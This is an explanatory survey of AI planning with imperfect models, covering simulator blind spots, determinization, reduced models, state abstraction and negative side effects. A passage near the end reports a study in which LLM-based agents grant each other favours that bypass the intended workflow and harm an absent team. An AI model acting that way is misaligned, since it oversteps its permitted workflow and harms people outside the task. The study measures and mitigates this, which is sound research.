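A simulator can produce icy mornings on demand, and nobody gets hurt when the robot slides. It can also replace some road testing. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, and gathering it on the road would take far longer. But it covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any new kinds that driverless cars might cause. The result also depends on how well the simulation predicts what the other vehicle would have done.

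Liu and Feng note that inaccurate simulation of other road users can mislead developers by making a driverless car look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained in it has no feature for "ambulance", so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. More training in that simulator cannot help, because the car cannot tell a road with an ambulance from one without, and the two need different actions.

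Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a way to find such places. They call a state of the simulator a blind spot if at least one real situation that looks like it makes the system's chosen action unacceptable:

$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \text{ that looks like } s_{\text{sim}}: \quad A\big(s_{\text{real}},\, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is the policy learned in the simulator, and $A$ is 1 when an action is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. An "oracle", which can be a person or a system with better sensors, judges whether an action is acceptable. The method uses a limited number of these judgements to estimate the probability that each simulator state is a blind spot. In states where the probability is high, the system asks for help instead of acting alone.

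The feedback can mislead in two ways. One unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions proves that it is safe, because a rare event such as the ambulance may not have occurred yet. When the oracle demonstrates the task instead of judging the system's actions, the system can act differently from the oracle without making an error, since both actions may be acceptable. Tesla has proposed comparing its software with human drivers in a similar way to find unusual events in traffic, but Liu and Feng found no published details.

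To deal with these problems, the method first uses an algorithm called expectation maximization to estimate how unreliable the feedback is and infer the true label of each state the oracle has covered. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states without feedback. Blind spots are rare in the data, so the method repeats the blind-spot examples during training and afterwards corrects the predicted probabilities to account for the repetition.

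In tests on two games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than simpler methods, and the systems avoided errors by asking for help selectively. Feedback that corrected a system while it was acting was informative because it concerned the system's own mistakes. Feedback from demonstrations sometimes missed important errors, since an expert may never enter the situations in which the system would fail. In other cases demonstrations were enough, because they taught the system to stay away from dangerous areas.

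The tests provide limited evidence about real robots because their "real world" was another simulated environment, and a program played the oracle by accepting any action whose value was close enough to the best. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the system can already observe. A car without a feature for ambulances might still detect that a vehicle is unusually large or an unusual colour. But if the robot's sensors cannot distinguish ice on the pavement from dry concrete, the classifier cannot identify the icy mornings, so the robot must either ask for help every day or risk going fast on ice.

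## What happens when a planner ignores unlikely outcomes?

Without the slide, every action in the pavement robot's model has one certain outcome. Planning researchers use the term "determinization" for removing chance from a model in this way. The planner then only has to find one sequence of actions that leads to the goal, so it doesn't need a value for every state or a response to bad luck. If something unexpected happens, the system plans again. This works well only if the system can recover from whatever the model left out.

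### Plan, act, plan again

The best-known program of this kind, FF-Replan, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

1. Convert the model into one without chance.
2. Pass the converted model to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
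3. Carry out the actions one at a time and observe the state after each.
4. If the plan has no action for that state, return to step 2 with that state as the new start. Otherwise continue until the goal.

There are two common ways to do the conversion. Single-outcome determinization keeps one outcome of each action, usually the most likely, and deletes the others. The version of FF-Replan that won the competition did this. All-outcomes determinization keeps every outcome but turns each one into a separate action that always works. Suppose a robot that tries to pick up a block succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise drops the block on the table. The planner can then choose between two actions, "pick up the block" and "drop the block on the table", with no information about which outcome is more likely.

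A planner can therefore make a plan that relies on an accident. Moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down, but "drop" does it in one. Yoon and colleagues think such shortcuts explain why FF solved some block-stacking problems faster with the all-outcomes conversion, even though it had more actions to consider. To carry out "drop", the robot tries to pick up the block. It usually succeeds, so the block doesn't land on the table as planned and the robot has to plan again.

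The all-outcomes conversion has a weak guarantee. If any sequence of events, however unlikely, leads to the goal, the converted model contains a plan that reaches it. Single-outcome determinization lacks this guarantee because it may delete an outcome that every route to the goal depends on.

Neither weakness matters much when mistakes are easy to correct. A robot that drops a block, for example, can pick it up again. Yoon and colleagues also argue that in many real problems the desired outcome is quite likely, so an optimistic plan often matches what happens.

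### The climber

Thiébaux and Little wrote a very small planning problem in which a bad outcome cannot be undone. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen, and the goal is to reach the ground alive. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back up. Climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

Calling for help is obviously the right choice. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined three methods of removing chance from such problems. Treszkai (2018) summarises these methods in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*. The table shows how each method handles the climber's problem.

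| Conversion | Cost of climbing down alone | Cost of calling for help and using the ladder | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most likely outcome | 1 | 2 | Climb alone |
| Make every outcome an action with a cost of 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone |
| Make every outcome an action with a cost of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help |

With either of the first two conversions, the planner picks the shorter plan. If the climber falls, they die and have no actions left, so replanning can't help. This is a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached.

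To compare the plans by expected cost, a designer has to assign a penalty $D$ to the fall. In the true model, climbing alone then costs $1 + 0.4D$ and calling for help costs 2. With a penalty of 500, which Pineda and Zilberstein used for dead ends in some of their experiments, climbing costs 201. The loss from climbing grows without limit as $D$ rises, but the simplified planner keeps choosing to climb because $D$ does not appear in its model. The designer has to choose $D$ carefully, because below 2.5 climbing has the lower expected cost even in the true model.

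A designer can avoid setting a penalty for failure by having the planner maximise the probability of reaching the goal. That probability is 1 for calling and 0.6 for climbing. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study this objective because many problems have dead ends that no policy can avoid entirely, for example when actions may fail or resources may run out.

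The conversion with logarithms produces the right plan for the climber because adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest cost is the one most likely to go exactly as predicted. But it can fail when an action has several good outcomes. Suppose the neighbours bring either a ladder or a rope, each with probability 0.5, and both get the climber down safely. Calling for help still works every time, but the plan "call, get the ladder, climb down" has a probability of only 0.5 and a cost of 0.69, as does the plan with the rope. The planner chooses climbing alone, which still has a cost of 0.51, because it evaluates an action by its single best continuation instead of adding up the probabilities of all the ways it can succeed.

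Another way to use fast planners is to plan for many possible futures. The planner in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) repeatedly draws a future at random, with every action's outcome fixed in advance, and finds a plan for it. It then averages the results for each possible first action. Climbing alone succeeds in about 60% of the sampled futures and calling for help succeeds in all of them, so the planner calls for help.

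This planner outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, but its authors also give examples where it goes wrong. One reason is that the plan for each sampled future can use knowledge that the real system won't have. Imagine nobody is around to help, and the climber can either climb down here or jump to a neighbouring roof with two old drainpipes and no way back. Each drainpipe holds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. At least one holds in 75% of the sampled futures, and the plan for each of these uses a pipe that holds. The jump therefore scores 75%, against 60% for climbing down here. A real climber would have to guess which pipe to use, and so would survive the jump only half the time.

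Little and Thiebaux called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if determinization throws away information that a planner needs. According to treszkai, they gave necessary and sufficient conditions for this. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the system's choice of action must affect which route it takes. There must also be a dead end that is avoidable but not trivially so, meaning that at some state on the way to the goal, two actions both leave some chance of success, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end. Even a planner that ignored probabilities would reject the riskier action if it could never lead to the goal, and no planner could do better than another if all actions carried the same risk.

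The summary goes too far in concluding that a planner that determinizes such a problem will do worse than one that reasons about probabilities. The climber problem meets all the conditions, and the conversion with logarithms still solves it. Ignoring probabilities is dangerous in problems that meet the conditions, but a particular determinization may happen to give the right answer. The conditions also concern only whether the system reaches the goal. A planner can lose time or money even when there are no dead ends, as the pavement robot does when it goes too fast.

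### Planning for a few surprises

A planner can consider several outcomes of an action without considering all of them. Pineda and Zilberstein define reduced models with two settings, $l$ and $k$. The model always includes some outcomes of each action, called primary outcomes, and $l$ is the maximum number of these per action. All other outcomes are exceptions, and $k$ is the number of exceptions that the plan allows for in a single run. The winning version of FF-Replan corresponds to $l = 1$ and $k = 0$.

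To keep track of the exceptions, the model attaches a counter $j$ to each state. The counter starts at $k$. As long as $j$ is above 0, every outcome can occur with its true probability, and each exception reduces $j$ by 1. When $j$ reaches 0, the model drops the exceptions and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes so that they add up to 1:

$$T'(\langle s,0\rangle, a, \langle s',0\rangle) = \frac{T(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'' \text{ primary}} T(s,a,s'')} \quad \text{if } s' \text{ is a primary outcome, and 0 otherwise}$$

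Suppose a plan has ten actions, each with one primary outcome and one exception, and the planner allows for at most $k$ exceptions in total. With $k = 0$, it considers one course of events. With $k = 1$, it considers 11, because the exception may occur at any of the ten steps or not at all. With $k = 2$, it considers 56, while the full model has 1,024. Counting exceptions in the state increases the total number of states, but the planner usually reaches far fewer of them.

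The system replans when the counter reaches 0. It computes the new plan while carrying out the next action of the old one, so that it doesn't have to stop, and the new plan covers every state that action might lead to. Pineda and Zilberstein showed how to calculate the expected cost of this process exactly, using the true probabilities, so they could compare models without simulated runs.

The approach was tested on the racetrack problem, in which a car has to reach a finish line in as few moves as possible. The state consists of the car's position on a grid and its speed in two directions. Each action raises, lowers or keeps the speed in each direction, which gives nine actions. With probability 0.1 the car slips and its speed doesn't change, and with a further probability of 0.05 the acceleration in one direction differs from the intended one. The track had 34,897 states and three alternative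 goals.

| Planning model | Expected moves to goals 1, 2 and 3 | Planning time for goals 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16.03, 14.96, 20.00 | 7,610, 8,244, 6,813 |
| Most likely outcome only ($l=1$, $k=0$) | 19.16, 20.14, 23.83 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Up to two outcomes ($l=2$, $k=0$) | 18.35, 19.28, 24.09 | 5, 2, 8 |
| Most likely outcome, one exception ($l=1$, $k=1$) | 16.42, 15.51, 20.69 | 26, 136, 126 |
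| Most likely outcome, three exceptions ($l=1$, $k=3$) | 16.10, 15.03, 20.15 | 3,640, 4,871, 8,093 |

Planning with the most likely outcome results in 19% to 35% more moves than the optimum, but planning with the full model takes thousands of times as long. Allowing for one exception brings the number of moves to within 4% of the optimum and takes less than 2% of the full model's planning time. Allowing for three exceptions brings it to within 1%, but for the third goal, planning then takes longer than with the full model. These times include replanning. The paper does not give the unit of time, so only the ratios are meaningful.

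Adding a second outcome without allowing for exceptions helped for two goals and made the plan slightly worse for the third. This can happen because errors in a model may cancel each other out. For example, one route might take 19 minutes on average and another 25, but a model that leaves out a rare accident on each puts them at 10 and 12. The planner correctly chooses the first route. If the designer then adds the accident to the first route only, its time in the model rises to 19 minutes and the planner switches to the slower route. More generally, Pineda and Zilberstein proved that the benefit of adding an outcome may not appear until the model contains certain others, so a designer can't safely judge outcomes one at a time.

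The second outcome in this test came from a learning program that had practised on a smaller track. In a separate comparison, Pineda and Zilberstein looked for the best choice of outcomes on each of three other tracks. The best models with one outcome per action performed 9% worse than the optimum on the smallest track, 28% worse on the middle one and 49% worse on the largest. With up to two outcomes per action, the best models performed 5%, 7% and 12% worse.

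All-outcomes determinization did much worse on these tracks, at more than double the optimal cost. When the driver chooses not to accelerate, the car still has a small chance of accelerating in any given direction by mistake. The conversion turns each of these mistakes into an action that always works, so the planner can produce a plan in which the driver never chooses to accelerate and relies on random errors to reach the finish.

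So far the planners had as much time as they needed. Pineda and Zilberstein also gave them a fixed time before each move, between 0.05 and 6.4 seconds. At 0.2 seconds or less, the model with the most likely outcome and one exception significantly outperformed all the others, including the full model, which needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to do about as well. For a system that has to act several times a second, leaving out some outcomes can therefore improve behaviour as well as speed up planning.

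### Which outcome to assume

If the model can keep only one outcome of each action, the most likely one can be the wrong choice. Triangle-tireworld, another problem by Little and Thiébaux, is an example. A car drives between locations on a triangular road map, and each move may leave it with a flat tyre. Only some locations have a spare. A car with a flat tyre cannot move, so a flat at a location without a spare is a dead end.

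A planner that assumes the car will never have a flat takes the shortest route, whether or not there are spares along it. If the chance of a flat is 50% on each move and the route passes through four locations without spares, the car gets past all of them 6% of the time. A planner that assumes a flat after every move has to route the car through locations with spares, because without one the car couldn't continue past the next stop. This route may be longer, but the car can change a flat tyre and keep going.

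Pineda and Zilberstein compared the two assumptions on ten problems of this type, with 50 trials each. When the planner assumed that every move ends in a flat, the car reached its goal in all the trials of nine problems and in 28 trials of the tenth, where the planner ran out of time. When the planner assumed no flats, the car reached it in 30, 10 and 4 trials of the first three problems and in none of the other seven. The paper gives the chance of a flat in this test as 60% in one place and 40% in another. Flats are far from certain at either figure, but planning as if every move ends in one gives an optimal policy for this problem.

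In a later test, the chance of a flat was exactly 50%, so the two outcomes were equally likely. A version of FF-Replan that keeps only the most likely outcome succeeded in every trial. Pineda and Zilberstein attribute results like this to how the program breaks ties, a programming detail unrelated to tyres, and conclude that breaking ties differently would have led to a much lower success rate.

Assuming the worst can also make a planner fail. In a model where a racing car slips every time it tries to accelerate, no plan gets the car off the starting line. In ZenoTravel, a travel-planning problem from the same competitions, the actions that complete a stage of the journey succeed with probabilities between 1/2 and 1/25. A failed attempt does little harm, because the traveller can try again. But in a model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, most of these actions always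 fail, so the goal is unreachable. The planner that used this model failed in almost every trial, whereas the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan always succeeded.

The all-outcomes version did badly on triangle-tireworld because its model let it always choose the lucky outcome. *Safe-Planner*, a 2021 paper on problems in which outcomes have no stated probabilities, finds a related weakness in replanners that use this conversion. Short plans that depend on luck are easy to find, so these replanners keep producing them. The paper's remedy is to plan with one outcome per action instead of putting all the outcomes into the same model.

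Since no fixed rule picks the right outcome, Pineda and Zilberstein wrote a program that learns which one to assume. It takes the smallest problem of a given type, tries every possible single-outcome model in simulation, and keeps the one with the highest success rate, breaking ties by lowest cost. The search took about two minutes at most. The program learned to assume a flat tyre after every move in triangle-tireworld and success at every stage in ZenoTravel. The method assumes that a small problem has the same structure as the large ones, which was true of these benchmarks but may not be for, say, a quiet test street and a busy city.

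Sometimes a planner does poorly whichever single outcome it assumes for each action. In an "exploding" version of the blocks world, putting a block down can set off an explosion that makes the goal unreachable. Even with the learned choice of outcomes, the planner succeeded at least once on only three of the ten problems when it allowed for no exceptions. It did better when it allowed for some, succeeding in 214 of 500 trials with one exception and in 252, about half, with three. The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 187 and 200.

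### Surprises in unsafe places

A system can also get into trouble while it is replanning, even if it can still reach its goal. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a driverless car that misses a turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection. They treat this as a negative side effect of simplification, since a system that plans with the full model has an action ready for every state and never needs to replan. Earlier methods with reduced models assumed that a system could stop and replan anywhere.

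Write $\theta'(s,a)$ for the outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$ that the reduced model $M'$ keeps, and let $D(s')$ be true if replanning in state $s'$ is unsafe. The negative side effects of the model are then the states

$$\mathrm{NSE}(M') = \{\, s' : T(s,a,s') > 0,\;\; D(s') \text{ is true},\;\; s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}$$

The set contains the states that the system can reach, that are unsafe for replanning, and that the model leaves out. Using the full model everywhere would empty the set but lose the time saved by simplifying. A designer could instead add a penalty for replanning in unsafe states, but the penalty has no effect if the model omits those states. It helps only if a program searches all the possible reduced models for one that avoids the penalty, and that search can take longer than the planning it is meant to speed up.

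Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's "0/1 reduced model" includes detail only where it is needed. For each state and action, it includes either all outcomes or only the most likely one. A person first lists the features that make a state unsafe for replanning. The program then takes random walks through the problem to create small sample problems, solves them, and estimates how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state from each state. In the experiments, the model included all outcomes if this probability was at least 0.25 and only the most likely outcome otherwise.

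The extra detail therefore goes into the states that lead to danger, because once the system is in an unsafe state it is too late to prepare. While a pavement robot is still on the pavement, its model needs to include the possibility of sliding. However, a fixed threshold ignores how bad the unsafe state is. A 10% chance of serious injury would fall below a threshold of 0.25, and a designer would have to lower the threshold to include it, which would make the model larger.

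The experiments covered three types of problem. The first was the parked electric car that can sell power back to the grid. Its model was based partly on four months of charging records from an American university campus. A state was unsafe if the car could no longer reach the charge its owner wanted in time. The other two were a racetrack with more frequent errors than in Pineda and Zilberstein's test, and a sailing problem in which the wind changes direction at random. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared their model with one that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and one that keeps two. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over 100 trials for each type of problem.

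| Problem and model | Unsafe states reached without a plan | Cost above the optimum | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, most likely outcome | 11.9 to 19.9 | 28% to 39% | 31% to 56% |
| Car charging, two outcomes | 6.6 to 12.1 | 27% to 48% | 16% to 29% |
| Car charging, 0/1 model | 0 | 5% to 11% | 21% to 46% |
| Racetrack, most likely outcome | 20.8 to 28.0 | 9% to 58% | 94% to 99.9% |
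| Racetrack, two outcomes | 0 to 16.3 | 6% to 30% | 34% to 99% |
| Racetrack, 0/1 model | 0 to 17.0 | 0.3% to 17% | 92% to 99.7% |
| Sailing, most likely outcome | 9.6 to 52.9 | 39% to 88% | 76% to 99.8% |
| Sailing, two outcomes | 11.6 to 33.2 | 13% to 80% | 40% to 90% |
| Sailing, 0/1 model | 0 to 13.3 | 2% to 7% | 72% to 97% |

Adding detail selectively eliminated the unsafe surprises in the charging problem and sharply reduced them in most of the others. It usually saved only slightly less time than the crudest model, but the difference was larger in the charging problem, where the saving fell from 36% to 22% in one version.

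The 0/1 model did not perform best on every racetrack. On one ring-shaped track it averaged 17.0 unsafe surprises, compared with 11.6 for the two-outcome model, although it had a lower cost. On a small square track it averaged 0.2, and the two-outcome model had none. On another ring the two models had almost the same number of unsafe surprises, but the two-outcome model came closer to the optimal cost.

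In one of the sailing problems, planning with only the most likely outcome led to an average of 9.6 unsafe surprises. Keeping two outcomes everywhere raised the average to 33.2, while the 0/1 model reduced it to 1.1. As in Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack test, adding detail to a model did not reliably improve the plan, and where the detail was added made a large difference.

These are proof-of-concept tests, and their definitions of danger are only stand-ins. In the sailing problem, for example, the definition of an unsafe state depended on the angle between the boat's direction and the wind, and on whether the boat was moving away from its goal. The results show that the method can protect a system from states already listed as unsafe, but they give little evidence of how well people would list the unsafe states for a real street.

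The approach depends on that list. Someone has to recognise that replanning is dangerous in the middle of an intersection and describe the danger using features already in the model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed learning the unsafe states from human demonstrations instead. But a careful driver may never stop in the middle of an intersection, so their demonstrations would contain no example of the danger.

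## What happens when a model leaves out features of the world?

If a model lacks the feature that distinguishes two situations, it treats them alike even when they call for different actions. This can happen even if the model includes every outcome of every action. Planning researchers use the term "state abstraction" for merging several states of the world into one state of the model. Designers merge states deliberately to save computing time, and accidentally when they overlook a feature.

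### Merging states

The colour of the front doors along the street affects neither the pavement robot's speed nor its risk of sliding, so leaving it out of the model does no harm. The weather does affect the risk of sliding. The table gives the cost per stretch, using the same figures as before.

| State | Go fast | Go slowly | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement | 4.6 | 2.8 | Slow |
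| Dry pavement | 1.4 | 2.0 | Fast |
| Merged, half of all days wet | 3.0 | 2.4 | Slow |
| Merged, one day in ten wet | 1.72 | 2.08 | Fast |

If half of all days are wet, the merged model makes the robot too slow on dry days, and it loses 0.6 per stretch on those days. If one day in ten is wet, the merged model makes the robot too fast on wet days, and it loses 1.8 per stretch on those days. Averaged over all days, the loss is lower in the drier climate, at 0.18 per stretch instead of 0.3, but all of it comes from the robot sliding into traffic.

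*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines merging as a function that assigns each detailed state to an abstract one. An abstract state's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the detailed states assigned to it. The planner solves the smaller model, and in each detailed state the system takes the action planned for the corresponding abstract state.

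Merging states is certain to lose nothing if they have the same optimal value for every action. The optimal value of an action, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices afterwards. Having the same best action isn't enough. Suppose the robot can reach the door by a quiet street in 10 minutes or by a crowded one in 30. On both streets the best action is to keep going. A model that merges the streets and weights them equally estimates 20 minutes for each, so at the corner the robot takes whichever street is nearer, even if it is the crowded one.

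Exactly equal values are rare, and checking for them often means solving the full problem first. That defeats the purpose of merging, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Abel and colleagues therefore calculated how much a system can lose if the merged states are only similar. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, and that the optimal values of any two merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. Then, from every starting state,

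$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{merged}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible total reward, and $V^{\text{merged}}$ is the total that the merged model's plan achieves in the real problem. Averaging distorts the value of an action by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because an error of up to $\varepsilon$ can recur, discounted, at every step. A planner that compares two actions may overrate one and underrate the other, which doubles the possible error. It may also choose wrongly at every step, which multiplies the bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

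With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is $200\varepsilon$. No policy can collect more than 10 in total, so the limit is meaningless once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05, or 0.5% of the largest possible total. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is meaningless once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.005% of that total. These are worst cases, and in simulations by Abel and colleagues, merging similar states made problems smaller at a limited loss. But the theorem itself is little reassurance for a designer whose system has to look far ahead.

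The condition also still refers to optimal values, which the designer may not know. She could instead compare the states' rewards and transition probabilities, which are already in the detailed model. The limit is then much looser and grows with the number of states. For the pavement robot's 21 states and a discount factor of 0.9, it is $38{,}000\varepsilon$.

Both limits cover only losses measured by the model's own rewards. For example, a robot might have to push a box across a room as quickly as possible, taking the same time to cross a square of rug as a square of bare floor. If its objective doesn't mention dirt, squares that differ only in their surface have identical values for every action. A designer can merge them with an $\varepsilon$ of 0, and the theorem correctly gives a loss of 0, but the robot will dirty the rug whenever the shortest route crosses it.

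### Effects that the objective does not count

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the box-pushing robot to explain negative side effects, which it defines as undesirable effects that are missing from the model and occur in addition to the intended ones. Real cases include the robot vacuum cleaners that smeared animal faeces and caught a sleeping woman's hair, and the driverless cars that stopped for seagulls. The car that drenches pedestrians is a hypothetical example.

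*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) classifies side effects by seven properties. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the dirty rug.

| Property | Possible values | The dirty rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Mild |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible for the robot, which can't clean |
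| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable unless rugs cover the whole floor |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Depends on the building |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic: every push across the rug dirties it |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Unobserved if the robot has no feature for rugs |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent it |

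The seagulls kept the cars from finishing their journeys, and a failure of that kind is hard to overlook. A robot that dirties rugs still delivers every box on time, so a record of its deliveries would contain no sign of trouble.

Researchers disagree about whether such effects come from the model or from the objective. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) attributes them to the incomplete model. It assumes that the best plan for the task in the model is also the best plan for the task in the real world. The users want the box moved quickly, and the robot moves it as quickly as possible. In this sense the objective matches what the users want from the task, but the side effect still occurs.

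Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a designer has to specify what the system should not do as well as what it should do. On this view, if an owner cares about her rug and the objective omits that preference, the objective is wrong. *Be Considerate* (2021) also attributes side effects to underspecified or incomplete objectives.

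For the rug, the disagreement makes little practical difference until somebody tries to repair the robot. If the robot's model records the type of floor, the designer can fix the fault by adding a penalty for pushing boxes across rugs, so calling the objective incomplete describes the fault well. If the model has no feature for the floor, the designer must add one before a penalty can depend on it. Calling the objective incomplete doesn't fit the seagull case well, because the cars' objective of getting through without hitting anything was reasonable, and no extra penalty would have enabled them to predict that birds move when a car edges forward.

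When the objective is at fault, a designer may not need to list every forbidden effect. Krakovna and colleagues add an automatically generated reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, because side effects reduce that ability. Other methods penalise any departure from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such penalties ignore people's preferences and so may also discourage welcome effects. *Be Considerate* adds that an effect can help one party and harm another, and proposes that systems learn to consider the future welfare of those around them.

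### Learning a penalty from feedback

A designer who can't predict the side effects can let the system learn about them in use. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. The system collects feedback about which actions have side effects in which states.
2. A learning program generalises from this feedback and predicts a penalty for every state and action.
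3. The system makes a new plan with two objectives. It puts its task first and uses whatever freedom remains to keep the penalty low.

If the system had to do its task perfectly, it would have almost no freedom left. Users therefore allow it a "slack" $\delta$, the largest loss on the task that they will accept in return for fewer side effects. In each state, the planner then considers only the actions

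$$A_2(s) = \Big\{\,a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta \Big\}$$

where $Q_1$ is the value of an action for the task alone. The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the slack over the steps, so that small losses at every step add up to no more than $\delta$. This is a cautious rule. It can exclude a route that loses a lot in one step even if the total loss would be within $\delta$.

A program can calculate how much slack a harmless plan needs. It solves the problem twice, once with all actions and once without those that have side effects, and takes the difference between the two results. If the box-pushing robot needs 20 minutes across the rug and 23 minutes around it, the slack is 3 minutes. If rugs cover the whole floor, no harmless plan exists, so the calculated slack is infinite and the user has to choose a finite value. She may also refuse the calculated value if, for example,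 avoiding the rug would take ten times as long and she would rather have some dirt on it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two problems, each with five maps of 15 by 15 squares. In the box-pushing problem, every action has a cost of 1, and pushing the box over a sensitive surface carries a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the surface. In the splashing-car problem, driving one square has a cost of 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed, and going fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The table shows how well different kinds of human feedback worked when the side effects were avoidable.

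| Feedback | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action that has a side effect | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | Weaker, since the system never learns about mild ones |
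| Corrections | Watches the system, stops it and names a better action | Needs little feedback but constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task, and the system treats any difference from its own plan as a side effect | Unreliable even with more demonstrations, though better than no feedback |

Learning by trial and error in a simulator also worked, whether the system tried random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The system needed little slack to avoid the side effects, typically no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. When Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed only part of that slack, penalties tended to rise, while the cost of the task hardly changed.

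When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval did worse because it doesn't show which harms are mild and which are severe. All the methods that use human feedback also rely on prompt, accurate answers, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people are slow and make mistakes. Since each kind of feedback has weaknesses, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the system choose the most informative kind as it learns.

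Feedback can't make up for a missing feature. In a further test, the box-pushing robot learned its penalties without knowing the type of surface, and the car learned without information about puddles or pedestrians. Both did worse without this information, whatever kind of feedback they received. Suppose the penalty for pushing a box across a rug is 10, and the rug covers a fifth of the floor. A robot that knows only whether it is pushing a box receives contradictory feedback and may settle on the average, a penalty of 2 for every push. Because that penalty is the same everywhere, the robot has no reason to go around the rug. It treats the rug and the bare floor as the same, just as the pavement robot did with wet and dry days.

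Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. The task has priority, so if every plan within the slack does some harm, the system chooses the least harmful one and continues the task. If people could get hurt, they write, the system would be expected to put avoiding harm above the task, and the order of the objectives might have to change. An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues stops the system when it can't avoid side effects. Learning from feedback is also a problem where safety is at stake, because the system may have to cause harm before anybody corrects it.

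*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to agents built on large language models. These agents grant one another favours that bypass the intended workflow, and some favours harm an absent team. Among what the paper calls "trap favors", the penalty reduced the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

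Telling the agents about the consequences of their earlier actions worked about as well without this drawback. An automatic check reported errors that appeared after their edits. Harm fell to 25.5% when the report listed all the files edited in the last round, and to 20.7% when it identified the code that had broken the tests. The agents also granted more favours than before, at 82.5% and 87% respectively. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the agents not knowing what an edit would break, which a penalty alone does not fix.

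### Changing the surroundings instead

An owner who can't change the robot's model can still move the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turned this idea into a procedure. The robot plans as usual and shows the user some sample routes. The user estimates the harm, and if it is more than she will tolerate, she picks the change to the room with the largest benefit:

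$$U(\omega) = \text{penalty now} - \text{penalty after change } \omega - \text{cost of } \omega$$

The robot then plans again in the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within the allowed slack, the user undoes the change and tries another. The robot's model does not need to include a feature for rugs. The procedure can also remove side effects that no plan could have avoided in the original room.

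Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the procedure in a box-pushing problem with 24 possible changes to the environment. The penalty was 5 for dirtying the rug and 0.2 for each square covered with a protective sheet, so covering a 20-square rug carried a penalty of 4, less than dirtying it once. After at most five sample routes, the procedure found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Learning from feedback failed in the same test because the robot's model had no feature for the surface.

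In a driving problem with potholes, the possible changes included filling the holes and lowering speed limits, and the car was allowed to do up to 25% worse at its own task. Trying all the changes eliminated the side effects after ten sample routes, whereas trying only four changes just reduced them. Car owners usually can't make such changes themselves, whereas a householder can cover a rug. The user also has to notice the harm and predict the robot's behaviour from a few routes. A permanent change may cause new problems if the robot later gets a different task or shares the space with other robots.

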